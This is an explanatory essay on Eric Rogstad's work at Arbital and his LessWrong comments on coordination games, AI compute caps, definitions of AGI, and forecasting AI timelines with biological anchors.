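# Eric Rogstad's LessWrong writing on coordination and rationality

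## Eric Rogstad, Arbital and the record of his writing

Eric Rogstad is a software engineer who worked on Arbital, a website for explanations and structured debate, from about April 2016 to early 2017. He is also a long-standing commenter on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning, decision-making and the risks of artificial intelligence, where he writes as ESRogs. In his biography there, he describes himself as an engineer at CoinList, a cryptocurrency company, and a donor to "LW 2.0", the rebuilt version of the forum. The biography is undated, so he may no longer work at CoinList. He has expressed his views on coordination, forecasting and AI mostly in replies to other people's posts, and many of these replies are a sentence or two long.

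Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in March 2009, using his posts from an earlier blog as its first content. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, LessWrong's purpose is to improve "epistemic and instrumental rationality", which roughly means believing what is true and acting to get what one wants.

It is not obvious to an outsider why a forum about good reasoning should also be a forum about AI. One version of the argument survives on Arbital as a series of one-sentence pages. It starts from existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin. According to this argument, the world needs something like a miracle of good thought to have decent odds of getting through, and people have to build on each other's thinking. For that they need a shared conversation, which the community did not have. A common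 set of posts that everyone expects everyone else to have read would help to create one. So even the reasoning part is a coordination problem, since people have to converge on a place to talk before they can build on each other's work. Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of the site's pages, lists Rogstad's name beside these claims. That is evidence that he worked on the pages, but only weak evidence that he believed the claims, because he also made pages out of other people's sentences.

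Coordination also matters to the risk itself, because many separate parties build and regulate AI. Alexei Andreev, the programmer who started Arbital with Yudkowsky, wrote in *What's up with Arbital?* (2017) that he was building a new blogging platform because it would help with existential risk. One reader found this baffling, and another explained that a platform that damages public discussion makes coordination harder, so a better platform is worth having.

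In these discussions, a credence is the probability a person gives to a statement being true. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome in its environment. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose a 50% chance of an outcome scored 10, and otherwise one scored 0, over a certain outcome scored 4, because the gamble's average score is 5. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but people mostly use the term for AI that matches humans across most mental tasks.

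### Arbital before and after Rogstad joined

*Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) is an insider's history of the project. Andreev warned that he remembered dates poorly and that the views were his own, but Rogstad, Yudkowsky and the third team member, Stephanie Zolayvar, reviewed the text. It is therefore decent evidence for the events and their order, but weaker evidence for why the project failed.

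Yudkowsky pitched the idea in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that basically all of them were dead, and declined, but he changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. They meant to solve five problems roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings for pages and ratings for users. To solve explanations, each page would teach one concept and record which other concepts a reader needed beforehand, so that the software could combine pages into a course for that reader. At the end of 2015 the site opened privately to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. It took many months for anyone else there to start using it.

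Rogstad and Zolayvar joined Arbital around April 2016. Arbital's index fits that date, since it lists Rogstad beside notes from a meeting with Yudkowsky on 19 April. "Co-founder" describes his role poorly, because Andreev and Yudkowsky had already been working on Arbital for about fifteen months. Andreev wrote only that Rogstad and Zolayvar "joined the team", though startups do sometimes call early arrivals co-founders.

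The enlarged team turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics because it thought a site about AI safety alone would not win general respect. Arbital's *By Tag* shows Rogstad's name beside a proposal to make an introduction to numbers the site's first project. He also worked on an outline for explaining the universal property, a core idea in the abstract field of category theory. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and readers loved it. Plenty of people wanted to read such explanations, but almost nobody would write them. At the height of this phase, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and, as far as Andreev could remember, 50 to 200 readers a day.

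In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time the team concluded that things were going badly. They had depended on Yudkowsky to decide which features to build and how, he often overruled them, and he was not in the office from day to day. Rogstad, Zolayvar and Andreev took over the decisions. After about a month of deliberation they dropped mathematics and went straight to debate, the second problem on the list. Andreev thought the pivot was right at the time, but he later regretted the shared leadership, which led to long discussions about minute details and slowed the work.

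### How a claim page worked

The new design centred on the claim page, which stated a single proposition for users to vote on. Users gave a probability for some claims and a degree of agreement for others. Kroeger, an Arbital user who found the official explanation confusing, suggested just telling people that there were two kinds of claim. The team hoped people would blog on Arbital and make a page for each claim they discussed. Other bloggers could then put the same claim into their own posts, so the votes and arguments would collect in one place.

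Arbital's *By Likes* attaches Rogstad's name to the claim that a self-sustaining colony off Earth would reduce existential risk much more than equally well-funded disaster shelters on Earth. Two bloggers who disagree about Mars could both embed that claim's page, and readers of either blog would see how opinion divided on this exact comparison. That is more useful than knowing how many people like the idea of space colonies. In *All of Eric Rogstad's Comments + Replies*, Rogstad quoted the wording from a Facebook thread where Paul Crowley had offered it as the proper disagreement to measure.

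The scheme depends on voters reading the sentence in the same way, and often they did not. Sanders, another user, objected to a claim containing the word "many", which could mean 5, 50 or 500. Without knowing how a voter had read it, Sanders could learn nothing from the vote. One Arbital claim page let users vote on whether claims are significantly more useful when they are fairly well specified. Its author tried to define "significantly more useful" as at least 30% more valuable to people sharing models. A commenter replied that the figure didn't make much sense, and the author admitted that removing the ambiguity had been harder than expected.

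Authors also couldn't simply fix a claim's wording after people had voted, because the existing votes would then attach to a sentence the voters never saw. But if nobody can edit a claim, people make new versions and split their votes among them. Arbital users debated having a clarification period before voting opened. One user wanted that period never to end, arguing that freezing claims immediately would create "a sea of variants". Rogstad reported that the team thought authors should be able to edit claims, with votes on earlier versions greyed out, but had not built this when he wrote. This looks like a sensible compromise, though a heavily edited claim would still end up with few current votes.

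### The split of 2017 and Andreev's diagnosis

At the beginning of 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. He came back believing that the debate platform would not work. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to keep working on it, though Andreev did not record Rogstad's reasons. The three considered running two projects in parallel, but after a discussion that Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, helped to mediate, Rogstad and Zolayvar left. Andreev went on alone with a blogging platform, burned out again, and gave it up around the end of the year.

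Andreev thought people wanted better online debate but would not do the work. He had written in *What's up with Arbital?* that people said they would love a debate platform, and that it took him a while to realize they were picturing someone else writing all the content. He included himself in this, and thought that calling this unwillingness a problem was like calling gravity a problem.

That is Andreev's view, and readers of both posts disputed it. Some pointed out that the team had barely invited anyone. Arbital had little presence on LessWrong, and by default a visitor to someone's blog could only propose a comment for the owner to approve. Andreev conceded that the team had probably made a mistake about openness. But he fairly replied that they had approached people who already blogged a lot and were excited about the platform, and that less keen people would presumably have done even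 less.

The objection about incentives is harder to answer. In the comments on *Arbital postmortem*, a mathematician whom the team had approached in 2016 said it was almost too easy to write answers on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site where a particular person asks and answers bring thanks and upvotes. Writing for Arbital meant choosing a topic and explaining it to an abstract audience for little credit. The mathematician was plainly willing to do the work unpaid, but did it elsewhere. A founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter added that Wikipedia runs on a dedicated community with ranks, feedback and social rewards, and saw almost no such design in Arbital. Yudkowsky had planned incentives for writers, but the team never built them.

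So the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Andreev's, which is that few people would write for Arbital as it then was. Andreev counted the activity on the rebuilt LessWrong as some evidence against his view, and in 2017 he called the claims part of the project "moderately successful". Nobody ran claim pages on an open site with working rewards for their writers, so we don't know whether Rogstad was right to want to continue.

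### Two accounts, mostly comments

When Andreev closed the company, he arranged to hand the software to MIRI, and in February 2025 LessWrong imported Arbital's content. That is why LessWrong now has an account named "Eric Rogstad" full of comments about Arbital pages. The account is clearly his, because its owner writes as a member of the team about what "we" will feature on the front page and introduces the outline for the universal property project, which Arbital's index also lists next to Rogstad's name.

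The evidence that the ESRogs account is Rogstad's is good but circumstantial. The handle looks like two initials and the first syllable of "Rogstad", and the ESRogs profile at the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work on AI safety, includes a comment praising one of Yudkowsky's Arbital articles. The biography does not give a full name or mention Arbital. The account is very probably Rogstad's, and attributing the CoinList job and the donation to him depends on that.

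Comments make up nearly all of this record. In one run of twenty entries on the ESRogs profile, eighteen are comments and two are top-level posts. The posts link to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two researchers on AI risk. The text of both posts is Patel's summary, so they don't show Rogstad's opinions. The Alignment Forum profile has no posts, but it includes his most sustained argument, a comment in five numbered parts replying to Yudkowsky's list of AI dangers.

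Some of Rogstad's comments correct only a word or a name, changing "phenomenon" to "phenomena" or "Larry Sumners" to "Larry Summers". In an early comment, writing as ESRogs, he questioned a statement that US inflation had been close to 1% a year over five years and 9.25% in total, since 1% compounded for five years is only about 5%. In another from that period, he explained to a commenter why a critic opposed funding MIRI, then known as the Singularity Institute. The critic's argument, which should not be read as Rogstad's own, was that advanced narrow AI might later make MIRI's work so much easier that there was little point in investing heavily now.

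*All of ESRogs's Comments + Replies* also mixes Rogstad's comments with the passages he quoted and the replies he received, sometimes with little to separate them, so readers can mistake other people's words for his. The distinction matters in his exchange with Wei Dai, a programmer with a background in cryptography, where Rogstad contributed only three questions and a guess. Wei Dai had written that it would be a big surprise if science and philosophy turned out to be the same. Rogstad asked whether the people good at each were so different, given that Wei Dai was good at both philosophy and programming. He guessed that the common factor was intelligence plus careful thinking, and asked whether machines could acquire intelligence without careful thinking. Wei Dai replied that cryptography is full of intelligent, careful people who are not particularly good philosophers, so some further ingredient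 must be missing, perhaps good philosophical intuitions.

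## Coordination: defection, bargaining and limits on AI training

Rogstad asked questions about other people's theories of coordination but never set out his own. He asked the most mathematical of these questions in 2020, in a comment on "What counts as defection?", a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. People on the forum often said that a player "defects" by gaining at the group's expense, but as far as Turner knew, nobody had formally defined the term.

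### When hunting hare is a defection

Turner defines defection relative to the strategies the players are following or have agreed to follow, with a weight for how much each player's payoff counts. A player defects if they depart from those strategies in a way that raises their own expected payoff but lowers the group's weighted total. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, but if one betrays the other, the betrayer gets 4 and the victim gets 0. With equal weights, this is a defection because the betrayer gains 1 while the total falls from 6 to 4. Players whose payoffs are always identical can never defect, because none of them can gain while the group loses.

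In the Stag Hunt, two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. Each gets R if both hunt stag and P if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets T and the stag hunter gets S. The payoffs satisfy R > T ≥ P > S, so each hunter wants to hunt stag if the other will, and hare if the other won't.

Suppose the plan is to hunt stag, and a hunter thinks the other will stick to it with probability p. Stag is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to this hunter, and hare is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Hare is the better personal choice when (1 − p)(P − S) > p(R − T), which rearranges to:

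p < (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

For the pair, the expected total is 2pR + (1 − p)(S + T) if this hunter goes for stag, and p(S + T) + 2(1 − p)P if the hunter goes for hare. With equal weights, hare lowers the total when:

p > (2P − T − S) / (2((R − T) + (P − S)))

Hunting hare is a defection when p lies between these two bounds. The bounds differ by (T − S) / (2((R − T) + (P − S))), which is always positive, so every Stag Hunt has some range of beliefs for which hunting hare is a defection.

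Rogstad tried to put the bounds into words. A hunter who is confident enough that the other will hunt stag isn't tempted by hare, and one who is confident enough that the other will hunt hare can hunt hare too without defecting. He then noticed that the second statement isn't always true. When T − P is at least as large as P − S, the lower bound is zero or negative and no probability can fall below it, so no amount of pessimism about the other hunter excuses hunting hare.

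With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 for R, T, P and S, the bounds are 2/3 and 1/6. A hunter who thinks the other has only a 10% chance of hunting stag expects 2.1 from hare and 0.4 from stag. The pair's expected total is also higher with hare, at 3.9 against 3.5, so hunting hare is the right choice. At 50%, hare still gives the hunter more (2.5 against 2), but choosing it lowers the pair's expected total from 5.5 to 3.5, which makes it a defection.

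If P is lowered to 1, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the bounds become 1/2 and −1/4. Even if the other hunter is certain to go for hare, switching from stag to hare raises one's own payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the total from 3 to 2. The total falls because a lone hare hunter gets 3, while two hare hunters get only 1 each.

Rogstad's observation is right except when the lower bound is exactly zero. In that case, a hunter who is certain the other will hunt hare leaves the total payoff unchanged by also hunting hare, so this isn't a defection. Turner's own example, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, is such a case.

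The result does not, however, mean that people in some Stag Hunts are obliged to trust each other. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, a hunter who is waiting alone for stag and switches to hare defects under the definition, because the other hunter catches fewer hares as a result. Few people would call this a betrayal. Whether the switch counts as defection also depends on stag being the plan. If both are already hunting hare, neither defects by continuing.

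The main objection in the thread was that payoffs cannot be compared between people. A commenter called jimmy imagined taking some milk from an absent neighbour and leaving some potatoes, and asked at what ratio the trade would become a theft. A nearby market would supply prices, but two people on a desert island would have none. Turner replied that he was only defining defection for a given set of weights, not saying where the weights should come from. This seemed a large limitation to jimmy, since a player could always say that the outcome mattered more to them. Turner answered that he meant the definition to describe behaviour, not to prescribe it, though he agreed with another commenter that comparability was a strong assumption.

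Rogstad's division of Stag Hunts depends on the same assumption, because the choice of weights can determine whether pessimism about the other hunter excuses defecting. Doubling the weight on the other hunter's payoff lowers the bound from 1/6 to zero in the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, and tripling the weight on one's own raises it from −1/4 to 1/8 in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game.

### Whether rival AIs would merge

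Wei Dai had found a different problem with weighted totals in 2008. He had earlier suggested that two AIs might do better to merge than to trade, by building a third AI whose utility function was a weighted sum of theirs and handing it their assets. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) describes a case where this fails. One AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other scores the same way for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each.

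A merged AI that weighted the goals equally would pursue whichever had the better chance of success, even if the chances were 51% to 49%. One LessWrong commenter compared this to first-past-the-post voting, in which minorities get nothing. If the AIs knew the chances beforehand, the one with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. According to Dai, it should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50% chance of success.

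When this example came up on LessWrong, Rogstad asked why the figure should be 50%, and whether it should instead depend on how likely each AI was to win a war. He wondered whether Dai was assuming that the two were about equally powerful and unlikely to destroy each other.

Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war 56% of the time, the staple AI would win 24% of the time, and the remaining 20% of wars would ruin both. The staple AI gains from any deal that gives it more than a 24% chance of staples. Both AIs would therefore prefer a lottery with a 65% chance of paperclips and a 35% chance of staples to war. The paperclip AI would reject an even lottery because its 50% chance would be lower than its 56% chance in a war. Dai's figure is about right only under the assumptions Rogstad had identified.

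Rogstad then changed his mind about this point. He reasoned that an AI with a 30% chance of success on its own needs slightly more than a 30% chance that the merged AI will choose its goal. Since the merged AI will choose the goal that is likelier to succeed, the original AI needs slightly more than a 30% chance that its goal turns out to have a better than 50% chance of success. Rogstad took this to be what Dai meant by "close to 50%".

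But that doesn't follow. Even if the chosen goal is sure to succeed, as Rogstad assumes, the AI's overall chance of getting what it wants is only a little over 30%. The 50% is a cut-off for choosing between the goals, and it works only if their chances of success add up to 100%, which they may not. He should have stuck with his question. His reasoning does contain the useful idea that if neither AI yet knows which goal is easier, their ignorance works like a lottery, and both might agree to merge before finding out.

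Another commenter proposed an actual lottery in which both AIs give up their power, someone flips a coin they both trust, and the new AI maximises the winner's utility function. That seems to solve the practical problem, especially if the coin can be weighted. But Dai's theoretical point still holds, because an agent maximising expected utility never strictly prefers a coin flip between two outcomes to the better of the two. The pair of AIs does prefer the flip, so it isn't behaving like a single expected-utility maximiser.

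Dai showed that different beliefs can cause the same trouble. In the example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so each values its own attempt at 2.7 and wants to try. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination 45%, value each attempt at 1.35, and leave the safe shut. Knowing this, the two would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals, but AIs may have to represent groups.

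### When one willing person is enough

Many actions, unlike a merger, need only one person's consent. On one of Arbital's claim pages, Rogstad responded to a question about trade-offs between two goals by pointing to the unilateralist's curse, described in a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. The curse arises when several people, all trying to serve the common good, can each take some step alone. If each acts on private judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. The claim's author replied that this was exactly what they had in mind, and hoped to work out how people should handle it in practice.

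Suppose five organisations can each launch a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. If at least three had to agree, the chance of a launch would fall to about 1%. Requiring unanimity would lower it further, but if the organisations misjudged good projects at the same 10% rate, a good project would be blocked 41% of the time, because a single mistaken organisation could stop it.

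For donors, the curse is strongest when one of them can pay for a whole project. A charity turned down by four donors can go to a fifth, who may be the one who has misjudged the project. The curse is weaker when a project needs money from most of them. It would also matter less if donors let charity leaders set the strategy, an idea Rogstad discussed on Arbital. Another user had heard a suggestion that donors who want to fund task A should usually fund task B instead if the leaders think B is more valuable. Rogstad asked whether "donor-as-silent-partner" was a fair paraphrase. Donors who defer in this way can't each push through a favourite project, but they also lose the chance to stop a bad one.

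Goals can conflict even when nobody has misjudged anything. In another Arbital exchange, Rogstad asked what an exchange rate had to do with a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The reply gave the example of a website that benefits from both article views and new users. Suppose one person's work gains 10 views for each signup it loses, while a colleague's gains one signup for every 20 views it loses. If the first person gives up 10 views to recover a signup, and the colleague gives up half a signup to recover 10 views, the site has the same number of views and half a signup more. The site would therefore do better if both people did less of this work, even though both are working for it.

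### Would a second developer skimp on safety?

AI developers face a similar problem if careful work slows them down. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably resemble each other, including in their alignment (how far they pursue what people want them to). He expected competitors to build their systems in basically the same way as the first successful developer, so aligned and misaligned systems would be unlikely to exist at the same time.

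Rogstad asked whether a competitor would be tempted to skimp on alignment if the first group had spent money on it and the system didn't need it for everyday work. Rogstad also asked whether Hubinger instead thought alignment would be so closely tied to training that a competitor would have to copy both. Hubinger replied that alignment would matter to anybody building an AI, and that copying the previous developer's approach would be the easiest and most risk-averse way to get it.

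This reply is persuasive only if the earlier method is public and takes few resources to use. Hubinger didn't directly answer the more important half of Rogstad's question, which was whether a developer could leave out the alignment work. If leaving it out saves months and does no visible harm to the product, a competitor has a motive to leave it out, and this could easily be a defection by Turner's definition. Other commenters argued over how much rivals copy each other. One observed that Second World War fighter planes were all much alike. Another replied that the Manhattan Project developed two different atomic bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work better, and both worked.

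### The compute cap

One way to stop developers from racing is to agree on a limit. Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023) proposed one for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten, so the target allows growth of 58% a year. The largest training runs were then growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or slightly more than threefold. Nardo wanted a simple number, like the 2°C climate target, that people could support while disagreeing about policy. The limit would have been 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in 2022, rising to 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026. It would not have allowed a training run the size of GPT-4's, an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, until March 2029.

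Writing as ESRogs, Rogstad objected that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Otherwise the world would have a permanent compute overhang, with far more computing power available than anyone was using for training. Someone could then fairly easily rush ahead and build something much better than existing systems. He pictured AI moving from a small, steady share of the world's compute to a much larger steady share, which would require AI's compute to grow faster than compute in general during the move. Racing through it would remove the overhang but might bring dangerous capabilities too quickly, so he favoured slowing growth while gradually closing the gap.

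A commenter called Hoagy pointed out that the cap already did roughly this. At 0.2 OOMs a year, compute doubles in log₁₀(2) / 0.2 ≈ 1.5 years, or 18 months, compared with 24 months under Moore's law. That is annual growth of 58% rather than 41%. Rogstad replied, "Ah, good point!" The post had at first given the doubling time as 8 months, a typo, but this can't explain Rogstad's mistake, since 8 months would be even faster. He later added that treating Moore's law as the limit might be wrong once stronger AIs helped to design and make chips. He still saw some merit in slowly closing the gap.

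Hoagy was right about the rate, but Rogstad could have made a better case than the one he defended. GPT-4 was about 18 times over the ceiling for 2023. If the compute available for a training run had grown from GPT-4's level at the pace of Moore's law, the cap would have taken about 25 years to catch up. So a large overhang would have lasted for decades, though it would have been smaller if the cap had discouraged companies from buying chips.

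Lukas Gloor, another commenter, questioned whether every plan had to avoid an overhang. Transformative AI might need little more compute than people already had, in which case a cap loose enough to prevent an overhang could also permit the dangerous system. Gloor thought it might be easier to stop defectors from exploiting an overhang than to solve alignment in a very short time. This is a strong reply if someone can enforce the cap, but one reader of Nardo's post doubted that anyone could police training spread across many sites. Another thought rivals would never accept a ceiling below GPT-4, which would leave them behind OpenAI until 2029. Nardo answered that setting the ceiling at the time of negotiation would reward whoever stalled.

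Katja Grace, an AI forecasting researcher, is less convinced that agreement is so hard. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) observed that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asked what stops four such powerful people from arranging a mutual pause. The question is fair, but her post leaves them to work out the details of verification.

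Developers far exceeded Nardo's cap. *Slowdown After 2028* put the leading training runs of 2024 at possibly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times that year's ceiling, and projected that the raw compute of the largest training systems would grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026. But compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than four times the estimate for GPT-4. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring perplexity instead, which is how well a model predicts text before its later training. A researcher at the evaluator METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*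 (2026), thought this much better than compute alone, because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. A developer could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable by shifting compute to that stage.

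## Clear claims, probabilities and admitting error

A limit on AI is hard to write if people mean different things by its central terms. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter wrote that general AIs already existed but were not yet powerful enough to count as "True AGIs". Rogstad, writing as ESRogs, asked what would make something a True AGI and said that people using "AGI" without defining it was becoming a pet peeve of his. He argued that language models already qualify under the broadest definition, so anyone who uses the term but means to exclude them is "smuggling in a bunch of unstated assumptions".

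Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that by AGI he meant an AI that could eventually reach the singularity (his shorthand for far-future technology) with no human help beyond keeping it running and fixing memory bugs. He thought this was the natural definition because the singularity is what makes AGI important. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had also noticed that using the term without elaboration had recently become "a lot more problematic".

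Nesov's answer is clear but hard to apply, because nobody can tell whether a system qualifies until it has gone a long way towards transforming the world. A system could also do a lot of damage without qualifying. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a definition that is easier to check in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He called a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. He thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. Two people who disagree about whether GPT-4 was an AGI could both accept this definition and these estimates.

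Rogstad's complaint about the older, looser usage of "AGI" still holds for public debate. Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher, illustrated the problem with three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a brain. The looser usage does work among people who had read for years about an AGI that might overpower humanity, since to them GPT-4 obviously wasn't it.

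He accepted some loose words, though. When someone complained that "lab" makes huge AI companies sound like small projects, he defended it as the standard term and pointed out that the critic had used it a few sentences later. Nobody in the discussion was confused about which companies it meant.

### Describing consciousness without the word

A standard remedy on LessWrong for arguments over words is tabooing, in which each side restates its view without the disputed word. Two people arguing over whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound may find, once they drop the word "sound", that they agree that the tree causes vibrations and that no one hears them.

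Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tried something similar with consciousness. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), he described about thirty informal interviews he held from 2008 to 2018, mostly with academics. When people defined consciousness with near-synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience", Critch asked them to describe its structure instead, in terms of "moving parts and/or subprocesses". He often had to push them two to five times. Working largely from memory, he listed 17 different answers, including introspection, pleasure and pain, and the sense of where one's limbs are. He concluded that people use one word for many different mental processes, most of which they value.

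A commenter called Paradiddle doubted that the method supported this conclusion. Rogstad asked whether Critch was just tabooing words and avoiding "semantic stopsigns", which are answers that end an inquiry without explaining anything. Paradiddle replied that someone asked to describe a refrigerator without using the word or a near-synonym could say "a cold cupboard for food". If people were asked instead to describe its moving parts, Paradiddle expected their answers to make it look, wrongly, as if they meant different things by "refrigerator".

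Paradiddle is right about this. Critch did taboo some words, as Rogstad pointed out, but he also told people what form their answers should take, and that invites theories of how consciousness works. Critch replied that consciousness is almost certainly a physical process and that his method assumed this. But a refrigerator also runs on a physical process, and people who disagree about how it works can still mean the same thing by "refrigerator". Critch also kept talking to people who held several views until they settled on one main idea, which probably made the answers look more distinct than they were.

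People may still mean different things by consciousness. *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* argues that intuitions fall into two camps. Some people find it obvious that an experience has a feel beyond the information in it, while others don't know what this extra thing could be. A better interview would ask people to explain what they mean without using the word, leave the form of the answer open, and then try a test case. Someone who answers "introspection" could be asked about an animal that feels pain but can't introspect. If they say the animal is conscious, introspection was their theory of consciousness, not what they meant by the word.

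### Ten forecasts at over 50%

Ngo's post also listed ten predictions, made "with >50% credence", about what neural networks would do by the end of 2025. These included that they would outperform most peer reviewers, make coherent five-minute films, and design, code and distribute whole apps. Rogstad asked whether Ngo meant over 50% for each prediction or for all of them together.

If ten forecasts are independent and each has a 60% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For that chance to be 50%, each forecast would need a probability of about 93%. Ngo's forecasts weren't independent, because fast progress in AI would make all of them more likely. Their joint probability could therefore be well above 0.6%, but it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely forecast.

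Ngo almost certainly meant each forecast separately, because he invited readers to give a median date for each. The distinction still matters for scoring him, because someone who gives ten forecasts a 60% chance each should expect about four to fail, whereas a single failure would make a joint forecast wrong. The same problem arises within individual items. One required both award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books, which is less likely than either alone.

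Another of Rogstad's questions showed that a single probability leaves out how large an error someone expects. On Arbital, a user called Benquo had voted 50% on a claim that giving about a dollar a day to animal charities would offset the harm of eating meat. Rogstad was surprised, because Benquo's own cautious calculation had made the donation ten times larger than necessary. He asked how much someone would have to give for Benquo to be 90% sure. Benquo couldn't name an amount. If the charities' estimates were wrong, Benquo thought, they were probably wrong by a huge factor, so a somewhat larger donation would hardly help.

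### Biological anchors

Rogstad's longest defence of numerical forecasting was about a report on when advanced AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to write it in 2020. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra first guessed how much compute it would take to train such a system, using several "anchors", such as the computing capacity of a human brain or all the calculation that animal brains performed during evolution. She then projected how much compute developers could afford each year, counting better algorithms as extra compute because they get more out of each operation. The forecast date is when developers can first afford the required compute.

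Yudkowsky thought Cotra's whole approach was unsound. Nobody expects a computer to become intelligent because it draws about 20 watts, as a brain does. He thought matching a brain's compute was little better as a guide, because evolution and engineers turn compute into intelligence in very different ways. He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. If Cotra pressed him on the direction of her error, he would say her dates were too late.

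One commenter thought the report was useful for the narrow purpose of persuading people who expected AGI in 2100 or later to expect it sooner. Rogstad, writing as ESRogs, didn't see why it wasn't "just useful directly". He argued that someone who had no idea whether AGI was one year or 10,000 years away would learn a great deal from knowing how much compute a brain uses. This wouldn't settle the date, because nobody knew how efficiently machines use compute compared with brains, and that relative efficiency changes over time. But people could estimate it from how much compute past and present systems needed to match humans at various tasks.

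Rogstad conceded that the report helps less if most of the uncertainty is in the conversion factor. Suppose the standard deviation of someone's estimate is one order of magnitude for the brain's compute and three for the conversion. If the two are independent, the uncertainty about the total requirement is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 orders of magnitude. Learning the brain's compute exactly would reduce this only to 3. With the two figures swapped, it would reduce it to 1. The anchors' usefulness therefore depends on how well anyone can estimate the conversion. Rogstad was much more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky was. Rogstad also asked why people who thought AGI only needed some undiscovered algorithm were impressed by AlphaGo and GPT-3, which kept using more compute.

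Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, took a similar view to Rogstad's in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), where he called the report a tool for informing timelines. He was defending his own organisation's work, though.

Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but that she had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, or a tripling. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 150.

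Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she thought researchers would find it easier to improve on a simple benchmark than on transformative AI. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. But later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more improvements are left to find.

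Allowing for all the errors, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander put the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

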